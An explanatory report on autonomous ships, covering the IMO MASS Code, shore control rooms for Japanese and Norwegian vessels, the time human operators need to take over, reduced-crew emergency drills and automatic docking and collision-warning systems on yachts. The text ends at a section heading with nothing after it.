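Under the code, the crew and remote operators "should always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions without putting the outcome of the task at risk. IMO's reason is that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations. This safeguard is sensible in principle, but it depends on the kind of long, uneventful watch that Bainbridge warned people cannot keep well. IMO asks companies to design watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive, but does not explain how.

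The code also gives no figure for the "ample time" an operator should have to take over, or for the "sufficient time" a new master should have before assuming command. Whether the time is ample depends on the situation. For a possible collision, the time available is the distance at which the ship detects the other vessel minus the distance at which it must begin to turn, all divided by their closing speed. The figures below are hypothetical.

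| Situation | Detection distance | Latest distance for turning | Closing speed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ship in open sea | 8 nautical miles | 2 nautical miles | 30 knots | 12 minutes |
| Fishing boat on a clear day | 3 nautical miles | 1 nautical mile | 20 knots | 6 minutes |
| Small boat in heavy rain | 1.25 nautical miles | 0.75 nautical miles | 20 knots | 1.5 minutes |

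An operator who needs three minutes to understand the situation and take control would have enough time in the first two cases but not in the third. If the navigation system tries to solve the problem before it raises an alert, the operator has that much less time. The designers could respond by slowing the ship in rain, adding better sensors or excluding heavy rain from the envelope.

The time available varies so much that there is a good argument against one figure for all ships. A number can also mislead, as Boeing's four-second assumption did. But IMO could have asked each applicant to state a takeover time for each mode of operation and test whether operators achieve it. The figure would fit in the description of the envelope or the summary of who does which task, but the code does not ask for one. Two flag administrations could therefore approve similar ships with very different ideas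 of ample time.

Saudi Arabia proposed that the code include provisions on how people and automation interact, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The committee put off considering them until an "experience-building phase", in which governments will collect evidence on how the code works. Experiments with remote operators have already produced some measurements.

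### One master, sometimes ashore

A ship's master, or captain, has traditionally commanded from the bridge. IMO keeps the role but allows the master to work from a remote operations centre (ROC). Several people may serve as master in turn during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment. If anyone else is on board, the master should be too.

This last rule protects the people on the ship, but it causes difficulties if taken literally. If a crewless ship rescues someone from the sea, the master should then be on board too, but may be hundreds of kilometres away. The chapter on rescue calls for a way for rescued people to communicate with the ROC, so its drafters evidently expected the master to remain ashore. The rule is most sensibly read as applying when people are on board by plan, but it would be better if the code said so. A technician who boards to repair an engine is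 a harder case, because that visit is planned.

The master must approve the voyage plan before the navigation system uses or changes it, and should have access to the ship's alerts at all times. When command passes from one control room to another, only one place should be able to control the ship, and both the ship and the remote operations centre should clearly show which one has control.

The code does not expressly forbid one person from being master of several ships at once. However, after an emergency alarm, dedicated operators, "including the master", should be able to take control until the emergency is over. A master of two ships could hardly do this for one while looking after the other, so the flag administration needs to see a plan for handing over the other ship.

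Remote operators should have qualifications at least equal to those that STCW, the convention on training and watchkeeping, requires of seafarers, plus training in remote operation. An administration may treat an ROC as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the usual watchkeeping rules apply in the ROC too. According to IMO's session report, one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of control rooms to decide this.

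In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, legal scholar da Luz identifies the main danger as a "capability gap", in which a master has responsibility without the information, time or means to exercise it. This seems right. The code makes it easy to identify the responsible person, but that person's ability to prevent an accident depends on the sensors, connection, workload and design of the controls, most of which other people chose.

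### Alerts, fire, intruders and rescue

In each of the Air France 447 and two 737 MAX crashes, a single fault gave the pilots several warnings. IMO wants at most one alert per situation, if practicable, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do. Operators should receive an alert when the ship enters a fallback state, needs one but cannot enter it, or loses a backup system. They should also receive one when a critical system is about to leave its ODD, which gives them time to act before the system becomes unreliable. In a control room with several ships, a workstation should sort alerts by ship and let an operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague.

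IMO's requirements for a fire depend on whether the compartment is directly linked to control of the ship. A fire in a single cargo hold should not cause a loss of control or force the ship into a fallback state. If the fire is in the room that houses the navigation computers, the ship should either stay under control or enter a fallback state. The ship needs one means of detecting a fire and an independent means of confirming it, such as a smoke detector and a camera. If nobody acknowledges the alarm, another should sound at the control stations and throughout the ship.

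Remote operators should be able to control each fire-protection measure separately. The extinguishing system should warn anyone on board before and during its release, because gas used to smother a fire can also suffocate people. Operators should also monitor the ship's stability, because water pumped in to fight a fire can capsize it.

An intruder could enter the control room in person or through the network, a danger that conventional ships do not face in this form. The company needs a way to detect the breach early and a separate mechanism to cut the control room's communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state, or another control room takes over. The ship should not reconnect to the first control room until someone has confirmed that it is secure. This is one of the code's more complete procedures. It must also address a conflict between safety and security, because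 an override that works immediately for an operator would work just as quickly for an intruder.

A disabled ship with no crew has nobody on deck to take a tug's line, so IMO extends the emergency towing arrangements in SOLAS to every ship under the code. If nobody can deploy the gear quickly by other means, an operator or the ship itself must be able to release it.

The law of the sea requires masters to help people in distress, and moving the master ashore does not remove that duty. Each ship should have its own rescue plan, equipment that works without a crew, and somewhere safe for the people it picks up. Da Luz points out that the master must be able to make the ship perform a rescue, so poor design could leave the master unable to meet a legal obligation. IMO does not explain how a crewless ship could lift an unconscious person from the water, which may be the hardest requirement in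 the chapter to meet.

### Five steps to approval

The applicant, usually the owner or builder, works with the flag administration through five steps, which may overlap. The central document, the concept of operations, describes the ship, its operational envelope, its fallback states and which tasks people and machines each do.

| Step | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design | Concept of operations, early drawings, high-level risk assessment and a first "approval basis", the requirements the ship will have to meet |
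| 2. Preliminary approval | Full risk assessment, summary of tasks for people and machines, list of departures from existing rules, and test plan |
| 3. Testing | Test procedures, results and their links to the design and the plan |
| 4. Final approval | Final design, a justification that it is equivalent to what the rules require, proposed surveys and any operating restrictions |
| 5. Operation | A new risk assessment for whatever part changes |

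The task summary should cover normal, abnormal and emergency situations and make it possible to judge the operators' workload. In IMO's example of a change, an administration approves a control room for one ship and the company then adds a second ship. The administration may have to review its original assumptions even though the first ship has not changed, because the operators now have less attention to give that ship.

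The test plan must cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, how the system reacts to faults, and the fallback states. Remote operators should take part in realistic scenarios before certification. Simulation may supply some evidence, but it should not replace tests of the full-size ship. These are good requirements, and Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS would not have met them.

A ship that passes receives a MASS (maritime autonomous surface ship) Safety Certificate. The attached record lists the ship's operational envelope, fallback states, contingency plans and approved remote operations centres (ROCs). An ROC needs a separate certificate for every ship it operates. The flag administration, or a recognised organisation, issues both certificates after a survey that includes tests of the ship and ROC working together. Surveyors return every year and after a major change, which may include a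 software update. Both certificates lapse if the ship moves to another flag.

During full-scale tests, the ship and control room can operate under provisional certificates that are limited to a particular area and period. In May, some delegates were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these certificates, according to IMO's session report. The adopted text gives the task to the flag administration.

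The chapter on software is much less detailed than the rest. It sets out eight principles, including reliability, transparency, accountability and robustness, most of them in a few sentences. The provision on unintended bias is one sentence telling developers to prevent it. The chapter mentions neither machine learning nor tolerated failure rates, and has no equivalent of aviation's assurance levels. For more detail, it refers to standards on software quality and functional safety, which were written mainly for conventional software.

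A flag administration assessing a neural network for spotting small boats would therefore find little guidance on how many training images the network needs, how well they should cover rain and darkness, or how to test the network on unfamiliar boats. The administration could use EASA's learning assurance, but IMO does not tell it to. IMO deliberately made the code technology-neutral so that it would not soon be out of date. That is a fair reason to avoid naming particular methods, but it does not explain the lack of requirements for training data.

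The principle that software should be "transparent and explainable" for all its decision-making processes may be too demanding for machine learning if read strictly, because nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches each result. Da Luz suggests a more practical reading, in which an explanation is sufficient if it lets the master judge whether the output is reliable in the current conditions. Even this is a high standard, because the network may give a wrong output with high confidence in conditions that look normal to the person supervising it.

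### The road to a mandatory code

Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the committee is due to work on a framework for the experience-building phase in December 2026. Development of the mandatory code should begin in 2028, and the code should be adopted by 1 July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032 under a new chapter of SOLAS.

IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) schedules the session for 14 to 18 December, so there is no result yet. The working group had hoped to draft the framework in May but ran out of time. Its tasks now include a standard form for reporting experience, a specification for the database, and requests to the specialist sub-committees that will review the code.

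If the committee agrees on the framework this month, governments will have little more than a year to gather evidence before work on the mandatory text begins. In May, several delegations called the schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group accepted that it was ambitious but kept it, leaving room to revise the 2030 target.

The data governments collect in the meantime matter as much as the dates. Da Luz recommends testing transfers of command, poor connections, simultaneous alerts from several ships and attempts to override a system under time pressure. Counting accident-free voyages would be easier, but it would show little about whether operators can take over when they have to.

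### Legal objections

Friedman (2026) gave the fullest criticism of the code in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, working from a draft because the final text was not yet public. Friedman argued that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship, and doubted whether any function could be completely autonomous under the code.

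The final wording answers part of this objection. *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (Spain, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom and IACS, 2026) reproduces a February draft that defined an autonomous process as one that automation controlled "without human assistance". The adopted definition covers a process that determines control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. A ship can do this while a person watches and remains able to intervene. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice-president of the classification society ABS, likewise describes autonomy as a continuum that still relies on people. But the practical difficulty remains, because an operator who must always be ready to take over can do little else.

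Friedman also interpreted the minimum manning rules as requiring people on board. The adopted code allows the manning document to assign a role to a remote operator, so a ship without a crew can comply.

A further objection concerns innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross a country's territorial waters without threatening it. Friedman thinks passage might cease to be innocent if an autonomous ship's cameras and other sensors unintentionally gathered sensitive information, or if its systems interfered with communications ashore. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea partly answers this objection, because the relevant provisions refer to acts "aimed at" collecting information or interfering with communications, and an accidental recording is not obviously such an act.

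A coastal state may still object to a ship that continuously films its naval base. Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS proposed wording to give port and coastal states access to a ship's logged data. The adopted text mentions only the flag administration and marine investigation authorities, so a coastal state has no general right under the code to check what a passing ship recorded. However, the resolution leaves governments free to require additional safety measures within their own jurisdictions.

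The same convention defines pollution as something that people introduce into the sea, and Friedman asks whether a spill caused by an autonomous system would count. This objection is weaker because the definition includes pollution that people cause "directly or indirectly", and a company that sends a ship to sea with oil on board has at least an indirect part in any spill. Oil that escapes from a conventional ship after a mechanical failure is still pollution, even though nobody chose to release it.

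Liability is a more serious gap. The code makes the master responsible for safe operation, but it does not settle who pays if faulty software causes a collision, or whether the master, the shipping company, the control room operator or the software developer is at fault. At the May session, one state wanted strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of fault, to be considered for ships with higher levels of autonomy. IMO's Legal Committee has its own programme of work on autonomous ships. Until governments agree on liability rules, national courts will have to apply laws written for ships with a crew.

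## Supervising ships from a control room ashore

Japan and Norway have ships in commercial service that can navigate by themselves while people in a control room ashore watch over them. The IMO code for autonomous ships expects a remote operator to understand a danger on a distant ship and take control in "ample time". The Japanese and Norwegian ships all still carry a crew, so nobody ashore has had to do this alone, day after day. The limited evidence on whether people can do it comes mostly from simulators and surveys.

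### Genbu and the other MEGURI2040 ships

The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, launched the MEGURI2040 programme in 2020 to relieve a shortage of seafarers and reduce accidents. The foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) lists four ships that Japan's transport ministry has approved to navigate autonomously. The ferry Olympia Dream Seto received approval in December 2025, the container ship Genbu in January 2026, and the cargo ships Hokuren Maru No. 2 and Mikage in March.

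Genbu, a 135-metre ship that carries containers between Kobe and Tokyo, is the only one of the four built for autonomous navigation. *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026), by the shipping group NYK, describes the kind of system the programme has developed. The system uses AI image recognition and radar analysis to find other vessels, then plans a route around them and steers the ship along it. The image recognition is presumably machine learning, but NYK does not explain how the route planner works. Genbu can also dock and undock by itself, and did so for journalists in Tokyo in March.

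The programme's backers compare these ships to Level 4 self-driving cars, which need no human intervention in certain areas and conditions. The transport ministry (MLIT) was more cautious when it approved the ferry. Its *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025) notes that seafarers are always on board for now, answering the radio and watching for the lights and shapes that other vessels display as signals. Satoru Kuwahara, the project's director, told NYK that the system is not meant to run without human intervention all the time. He wants the bridge to be empty but people to stay aboard, so that they can step in when traffic is heavy or the system becomes unstable.

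There appears to be no public count of how often crews have intervened on commercial voyages. The nearest figure comes from an earlier test voyage of 1,600 kilometres by 'K' Line, the company leading the work on Hokuren Maru No. 2. Its system operated for about 96 per cent of the time in the waters it was designed for, according to India Shipping News' *‘K’ Line completes 1,600 km autonomous vessel test voyage*. On a 40-hour voyage, the other 4 per cent would come to more than an hour and a half. It is unclear from the percentage whether the crew took over once for a long stretch or twenty times at short notice, and short-notice takeovers would be much harder for someone ashore. The ferry is in commercial service, but its operator plans to wait until its crew know the system better before using the functions fully, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency.

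### How control passes

A MEGURI2040 ship's level of automation changes with the waters and conditions during a voyage. The DFFAS+ Consortium, a group of companies in the programme, defines five statuses. In *Assumptions Regarding the Envisioned MASS* (2026), Koichi Kondo of Japan's training agency for seafarers assumes the bridge staffing shown in the last column below for ships of 700 gross tonnage and over.

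| Status | What people do | People on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Steer, or set a heading for the autopilot | 2 |
| Track control | Watch constantly while the ship follows a set track | 2 |
| Monitoring with approval | Check the system from time to time and approve its actions | 2 |
| Monitoring mind on | Keep the system in mind, because its status may drop at short notice | 1 |
| Full autonomous | Nothing, while conditions hold | 0 |

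The bottom two rows show plans for smaller crews. If the status drops while one officer is on the bridge, that officer and an operator ashore would make up the usual watch of two. If the bridge is empty, two operators ashore would navigate until the crew arrive. One of them, called the monitoring operator here, keeps watch and steers as instructed. The other, the senior operator, decides when and how to avoid other vessels.

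*Monitoring of One Vessel* (Kato, 2026) describes a simulated control room that follows this plan. The screen shows the ship's current status, its planned and actual course and speed, the weather, and the condition of the data link and the navigation system. An operator can use it to ask the crew to take manual control, and a clock counts the time until they acknowledge. The system raises an alert if another vessel is due to pass too close (for example, within about 0.7 nautical miles ahead) in less than 12 minutes. A command from the ship's bridge overrides one from the control room, which overrides the automatic system. That order is sensible because people on the ship can look out of the window and do not need the data link.

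Kato noted in June 2026 that remote operators were not yet in service. The programme's permanent centre, in Nishinomiya near Kobe, currently supports crews. Its staff can monitor engines and plan voyages, and in March they supported Genbu and the ferry at the same time. When the centre sends a ship a new route, the ship changes course to follow it, according to *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*.

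### Yara Birkeland and the three-ship trial

Yara Birkeland is an electric container ship that carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles along the Norwegian coast, from Porsgrunn to Brevik, in about an hour. Its owner, Yara, says it made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. The crew has shrunk from five to three, and Kongsberg, which supplied the technology, expected it to fall to two once a technician moved ashore. The control room in Horten can take over and steer the ship remotely.

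Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes how Massterly, the company that runs the control room, has expanded its work in steps. It received approval for shore-based operation of one ship in July 2025 and of two ships per operator in October. In February 2026 it began a trial with three: Yara Birkeland and two cargo ships, Marit and Therese, owned by the food wholesaler ASKO. On the first shift, technician Kenneth Vestly watched all three using alarms, camera pictures and drawings of the ships, and kept in touch with the crew on each bridge.

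Having one operator for three ships is less advanced than it sounds, because the project, Chief-to-Shore, mainly moves the engineer's job ashore. The bridge crews stayed on board. An engineer who sees a pump overheating will often have longer to respond than a navigator who sees a ferry ahead. Vestly said that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". The trial is useful evidence that one technician can look after the machinery of three ships on short routes, but it hardly shows that one navigator could keep three ships from colliding.

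### How long a takeover takes

Few researchers have measured how long a remote operator needs to take control. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a study of AI hazard detection for ships, cites the first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that a takeover lasts more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. It also cites surveys about conventional merchant ships, in which mariners estimate that a takeover takes minutes, including the walk to the controls, though their answers vary widely. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) examined whether the time needed depends on experience at sea, traffic, weather and fatigue. Survey answers are estimates, and mariners may overestimate or underestimate their own speed.

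The experiment in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* comes closest to work in a control room. Its 32 participants, who included navigators and gamers, passively watched one or three simulated ships for 5 or 30 minutes and then had 20 or 60 seconds to intervene. Some had help from a decision-support system. Even 60 seconds is well short of the minutes that mariners think they need.

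The newer Japanese studies examine skills and workload but do not settle the timing. Kato had 16 deck officers work in pairs to control a single simulated ship that had to avoid others. They also steered with a delay in the data link. The officers then rated a list of skills and judged all of them necessary. They also stressed the value of time at sea, as might be expected of a group that included nine captains. Those with at least five years' experience tended to combine reports from the crew and the monitoring operator before deciding, so Kato considers such experience important for the senior operator. The assumed conditions were mild, with daylight, at least 10 nautical miles of visibility and little wind.

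In *Multi-vessel Monitoring* (Murai, 2026), one experienced captain watched recordings from four ships while sensors tracked his gaze and heartbeat. Where he looked depended on how crowded the waters were, and his mental workload stayed stable. But this was only one expert, and he could not intervene, so the result is little evidence of what the workload would be when he has to act.

### Seven and a half minutes

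A calculation shows why the difference between 20 seconds and several minutes matters. Suppose that ship A and another vessel are three nautical miles apart on a collision course, closing at 24 knots. They will meet in 3 ÷ 24 hours, or 7.5 minutes. In the table, the time needed to understand the situation and take control is 20 seconds for the fast operator, the lower bound from the inland vessels, and three minutes for the slow operator, consistent with the surveys. The other times are assumptions.

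| | Fast operator | Slow operator |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 30 s |
| Sensors detect and track the other vessel | 30 s | 30 s |
| Alert arrives and the operator notices it | 10 s | 10 s |
| Operator understands and takes control | 20 s | 3 min |
| Operator decides what to do | 30 s | 30 s |
| Ship turns clear | 2 min | 2 min |
| **Time to spare** | **4 min** | **1 min 20 s** |

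Both operators save ship A. Suppose that ship B meets the same danger at the same moment, and that each operator stays with ship A until it has turned clear. The fast operator finishes with ship B after 6 minutes 20 seconds, just over a minute before the collision. The slow operator would need 11 minutes 40 seconds, which is more than four minutes too long. Even if the slow operator left ship A as soon as it began to turn, finishing with ship B would take 9 minutes 40 seconds, which is still too long.

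A colleague could take ship B instead. If the colleague is already at a workstation, ship B has the same margin as ship A. If the colleague needs a minute to sit down and connect, the margin for a slow operator falls to 20 seconds.

An earlier alert helps more. Kato's 12-minute threshold would let even the slow operator save both ships, though with only 20 seconds to spare. The sensors would have to detect the other vessels at 4.8 nautical miles, which is realistic for a large ship but much less so for a small boat in rain. The automatic system could also give the operator more time by taking a safe action while the operator catches up, as *Foundation models on the bridge* recommends. If ship A accounted for 12 knots of the 24-knot closing speed and could slow to 6 knots at once, the operator would have 10 minutes instead of 7.5. A real ship takes a while to slow down, so the gain would be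 smaller.

### How many ships can one person watch?

One proposal, the "six-ships concept", would have a single operator supervise up to six vessels in open sea with little traffic, looking at each for about 10 minutes an hour. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) casts doubt on this plan, because even one uncrewed ship is hard to monitor effectively with current displays. Operators ashore also lose what seafarers call ship sense, including the feel of the vessel's motion.

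Inspecting six ships for 10 minutes each takes the operator the whole hour and leaves each ship unobserved for 50 minutes at a time. If a danger arises at a random moment and leaves 7.5 minutes before a collision, the chance that the operator does not look at that ship in those minutes is (50 − 7.5) ÷ 60, or about 71 per cent. The inspections therefore add little protection against collisions, and the concept depends almost entirely on the ship raising an alert.

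Kondo's scheme bases the number of ships a team ashore can watch on the traffic around them. In his example, a team could watch three or four ships if most of them were in open sea with no other vessel within a certain distance, which the draft leaves blank. The limits are less strict for a team with two ships. When one ship's status drops, its team would concentrate on steering it and immediately hand the others to a different team.

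This arrangement is much safer than the six-ships concept, but it needs a spare team. If 'K' Line's 4 per cent held for each of four ships and the interruptions were unrelated, at least one ship would need people about 15 per cent of the time, and two or more would need them at once for about 13 minutes a day. The overlap would probably be longer, because ships on the same coast meet the same fog. A large centre could share a spare team among many ships, but a centre with only four would save less labour than the number of ships per operator suggests.

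### What the classification society asks for

ClassNK, the Japanese classification society, grades automatic navigation from 1, where people make the decisions, to 3, where human intervention is basically unnecessary. Marine Link's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026) reported that ClassNK gave Genbu the notation AUTO-Nav2(All) in April 2026. The 2 means that people monitor the system, which describes Genbu better than "Level 4" does.

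Yamada (2026), in *Overview of Inspections Conducted by ClassNK in the MEGURI2040*, explains what an applicant has to provide. The main document is the concept of operations that IMO's code also asks for. Besides the ship's limits, fallback states and division of tasks, it has to cover:

- the control room's functions, and the number, layout and redundancy of its systems;
- the minimum safe crew;
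- when control switches between people and the system, and how one centre hands over to another;
- how good the data link must be, including its delay and its backups.

Surveyors then attend tests in the factory, on board and at sea. Software tests include simulated encounters in busy parts of Tokyo Bay. These tests measure how closely the ship passes others, and captains who know the waters judge the results. Transport ministry inspectors also want to see the override and fallback functions work, and the ministry's set of basic collision scenarios contains 84 encounters, according to Midorikawa (2026) in *Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*.

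These tests cover the ship thoroughly but the operator less so. Like IMO's code, ClassNK's list of documents and tests does not include a measured takeover time. Its detailed annex on remote operation covers monitoring and controlling machinery, which suits what control rooms do today but would not be enough for a centre that steers ships around traffic.

The seafarers' training agency is developing training requirements instead. *Proposed Competency Requirements and Training Curriculum for RO* (Kondo, 2026) proposes separate standards for the monitoring operator and the senior operator. Monitoring operators must be able to use a flat display to picture the view from the bridge, notice when the display has frozen, decide which ship needs attention first, and hand ships over when there are too many. Senior operators must recognise a collision risk and act on it earlier than an officer on board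 would, to allow for what they cannot see from shore. Monitoring operators would train mainly on a simulator. Senior operators would also take a discussion-based course for people who have held responsibility at sea.

The draft requires the right skills. It would be stronger if the simulator exercises also had a time limit taken from the ship's operational envelope, and if two ships needed help at once in some of them.

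### Smaller crews, fire and flooding

The All Japan Seamen's Union supports MEGURI2040. Its president, Mitsuharu Matsuura, said in March that the technology would reduce crews' workloads and make life on board more rewarding, and hoped it would attract a new generation. Whether it does will depend on how companies use the time saved, and workloads may not fall if crews become smaller. Kuwahara's plans would cut the navigation watch on a typical coastal cargo ship from six people to three, move the chief engineer ashore, and perhaps let holders of an entry-level licence run ships that now require a higher one.

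Kuwahara answers that there are too few seafarers to hire. Some coastal and passenger ships have already stopped running for lack of crew, and he argues that regional control rooms could employ people with experience at sea. He also wants to reduce the job's hours and mental strain. This is a good argument for automating the watch, but it does not address emergencies, when a crew's size matters most.

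In October 2025 Genbu's crew held an engine-room fire drill in port (Sakurai, 2026, *Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing*). The ship normally has eight or nine people aboard, but the drill used six. They had to confirm the fire, shut doors and ventilation dampers, account for everyone, and simulate flooding the engine room with carbon dioxide. The target time was 10 minutes.

| Drill | Time to release of gas |
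|---|---|
| First run | 7 min 27 s |
| Second run, with stricter safety checks | 7 min 28 s |
| Third run, with one engineer injured and out of contact | 11 min 32 s |

Six people coped well when nothing else went wrong. In the third run they missed the target, and the log contains no record of a roll call before the gas was released or of an order to release it. On a real ship, releasing the gas without a roll call could suffocate the person the others were trying to rescue. Sakurai attributes the problems to having too few people and to confusion in the chain of command, and cautions that the results apply only to the conditions of the drill.

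Someone ashore could have done part of the master's job, such as calling the coastguard and warning nearby ships, and might have kept better track of the roll call. But the other five had physical work to do, and a shore operator cannot shut a manual damper or carry an unconscious engineer up a ladder. The chief engineer was also on board during the drill, commanding the fire control room and releasing the gas. If the chief engineer moves ashore, as Kuwahara proposes, a ship with two engineers would have only one left on board. The six-person result therefore does not support that plan, and the company would need to repeat the drill without the chief engineer, including the version in which the remaining engineer is hurt.

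An operator ashore would be similarly limited in dealing with flooding. They could start pumps and close powered watertight doors while the ship still had electricity and a data link, but they could not patch a split pipe, prop up a bulging bulkhead, or look into a compartment after water had disabled its sensors.

Sakurai suggests that complicated emergencies may call for equipment that physically prevents human error, and that a ship with no crew may also need equipment that works without a crew. For a fire like the one in the drill, such equipment could include powered dampers, a reliable way to locate everyone on board, and a lock that blocks the gas until the engine room is empty. Companies should count its cost against the wages they expect to save.

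## Yachts with automatic docking and navigation

The Japanese container ship Genbu carries a professional crew even while it navigates itself. On a yacht with automatic docking, the owner may be the only person aboard who can drive the boat, and is usually the lookout as well. Passengers may be swimming off the stern shortly before the engines start. Some of the systems sold for these boats use machine learning, and their makers rely on the skipper to catch any failure.

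### What is on sale in 2026

Position holding, the simplest function, uses satellite positioning and the engines to keep the boat roughly in place against wind and current. In assisted docking, the skipper steers with a joystick while the system corrects for wind and current. Volvo Penta's *Assisted docking system* calls this a hybrid of automated and manual docking. If the skipper lets go of the joystick, the boat holds its position, according to BoatUS's *Artificial Intelligence on Boats*. Bylett (2026) reports in *Making stressful situations calm* that Volvo Penta also offers the function to professional crews.

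With automatic docking, the skipper only chooses the berth. Simrad, an American-owned electronics brand, sells one such system, AutoCaptain. Avikus, a subsidiary of the Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai, launched a competing system in February 2026 that combines docking with a "smart autopilot", according to Boating Industry Canada's *Avikus Marks Milestone in Autonomous Vessel Operation With Launch of NEUBOAT Control* (2026).

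Ordinary autopilots can follow a stored route, but the boatbuilder Axopar warns in *Joystick piloting* that they do not respond to hazards, obstacles or swimmers. For superyachts, Robosys Automation offers software that plans routes, avoids other vessels and controls the yacht. In September 2026 the company linked the software to a sonar that detects shallow water and submerged objects ahead, according to MarineLink's *Robosys VOYAGER AI Integrated into FarSounder Forward Looking Sonar* (2026).

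### How AutoCaptain docks a boat

AutoCaptain has six stereo cameras around the boat. Each has two lenses 27 centimetres apart, and a computer compares their pictures to calculate distances and map everything in view. A trained model sorts the objects into boats, docks and obstacles. Powerboat & RIB's *AutoCaptain* (2026), an article sponsored by Simrad, explains that the developers collected the training data at boat-club locations across the United States. They also tried lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but reflections from the water made it unreliable.

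The skipper opens an app on the boat's display, confirms that they will stay at the helm, and drags a picture of the boat into the chosen berth. The system needs about four feet (1.2 metres) of space on either side of the boat, according to Andreae in *This boat can go dock itself!*. If the berth is big enough, the system plots a path and waits for the skipper to press a button. It then works the throttles, the steering and, if there is one, the bow thruster. It pauses or finds another way round if a kayak crosses the path. Once the boat is alongside, the system holds it against the dock while someone ties up.

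With Simrad's AutoCaptain, the skipper approves the plan but only supervises the manoeuvre, and the boat keeps moving if they look away. They can stop the manoeuvre by pressing a button on the screen or moving the joystick or throttles, which puts AutoCaptain into standby. A manager at Brunswick, Simrad's parent company, compared the system to a "level two-plus" car and said "It's hands-off, but you're at the wheel" (Schmidt, 2026, *Simrad AutoCaptain Brings Autonomous Docking to Production Boats*).

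Schmidt also quotes a Navico executive as saying that the system gets smarter the more objects it sees, though according to the sponsored article, the model does not learn once installed and changes only through software updates.

According to Simrad's *AutoCaptain Important Disclosures and Safety-Related Warnings*, AutoCaptain detects only objects above the water, such as boats, docks and pilings, and does not detect shallow water, submerged hazards or swimmers. Fog, haze and poor light shrink the area it can map. It can push against wind and current only as hard as the boat's joystick system can.

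There is little independent evidence of how well the system works. Andreae had not yet seen it in use and questioned how well it would work in Mediterranean ports, where a berth is often only a couple of feet wider than the boat. The sponsored article calls it reliable in low light, but Andreae thought it might work poorly in the dark. Nobody appears to have published a count of successful dockings, skippers' interventions or collisions with the dock.

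Schmidt reported that the Boston Whaler 405 Conquest was the only boat available with AutoCaptain in October 2026. Saxdor, a Finnish builder, had just announced that it would also adopt the system, according to Trade Only Today's *Saxdor Integrates Simrad AutoCaptain* (2026). Owners cannot add AutoCaptain to an existing boat.

### A fallback that keeps the propellers turning

If AutoCaptain cannot find a safe path or complete a manoeuvre, it disengages, switches to position holding and displays a notice. Simrad expects the skipper to take over immediately.

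Holding position is a reasonable fallback in open water, but a marina leaves little room for error. AutoCaptain runs on engines and controls from Mercury Marine, another Brunswick company. Mercury Marine's *On the Water* (2015), an older manual for its position-holding function, Skyhook, gives a typical holding radius of 10 metres, which may sometimes grow to 30. It tells skippers not to use Skyhook close to a dock, a piling, another vessel or a swimmer. A boat that needs 1.2 metres on either side could hit its neighbour while staying within that radius. The newer AutoCaptain may well hold position more tightly, but Simrad gives no figure and should publish one.

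Position holding also keeps the propellers turning. Mercury tells the skipper to check that nobody is in the water, to keep passengers off the swim platform and boarding ladder, and to stop the engines if anyone enters the water nearby. On a compatible display, the status alternates between "SkyHook active" and "Propeller injury hazard", according to Raymarine's *SkyHook mode*. AutoCaptain's fallback is therefore dangerous to a swimmer behind the boat, and because AutoCaptain cannot detect the swimmer, only the skipper can decide to stop the engines.

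### Cameras that warn but do not steer

SEA.AI's Watchkeeper is a collision-warning system for boats under 60 feet. The company's first product, in 2018, was for people sailing alone, according to Yachting's *Sea.AI Watchkeeper Enhances Safety At Sea*. That product was meant to detect what other equipment misses, because many small craft do not broadcast their position over the automatic identification system (AIS) and radar can overlook them.

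Watchkeeper's low-light and thermal cameras film the water ahead. Its software detects floating objects, compares them with a database of more than 18 million images, and tracks them. If an object is a threat, the skipper gets a picture and a sound that indicate what it is and how urgent the danger is, according to Motor Boat & Yachting's *Can the new SEA.AI watchkeeper stop your worst boating fear?* The skipper then has to steer or slow down. Because Watchkeeper doesn't control the yacht, the skipper has nothing to override, but the yacht also won't avoid the object if the skipper is asleep or out of earshot.

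The warning can also come late. Watchkeeper can detect a sailing boat at up to 2,500 metres and a person in the water at up to 220 metres, depending on the model, the height of the camera and the conditions. The table shows how long a boat on a straight course would take to reach a stationary object at those distances.

| Boat's speed | Person in the water | Sailing boat |
|---|---|---|
| 6 knots | 71 seconds | 13 minutes 30 seconds |
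| 20 knots | 21 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 30 knots | 14 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

The camera's warning is valuable to a sailor crossing an ocean at six knots. The driver of a fast motorboat would have at most 14 seconds to hear the alarm, spot a swimmer's head in the waves and turn, so having the camera does not justify going fast where people swim. SEA.AI intends the equipment to supplement human watchkeeping, radar and AIS, not replace them, according to Vision Systems Design's *Nautitech, Sea.AI GmbH Adding Machine Vision Safety Features to Seafaring Sailboats*.

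### The lookout duty

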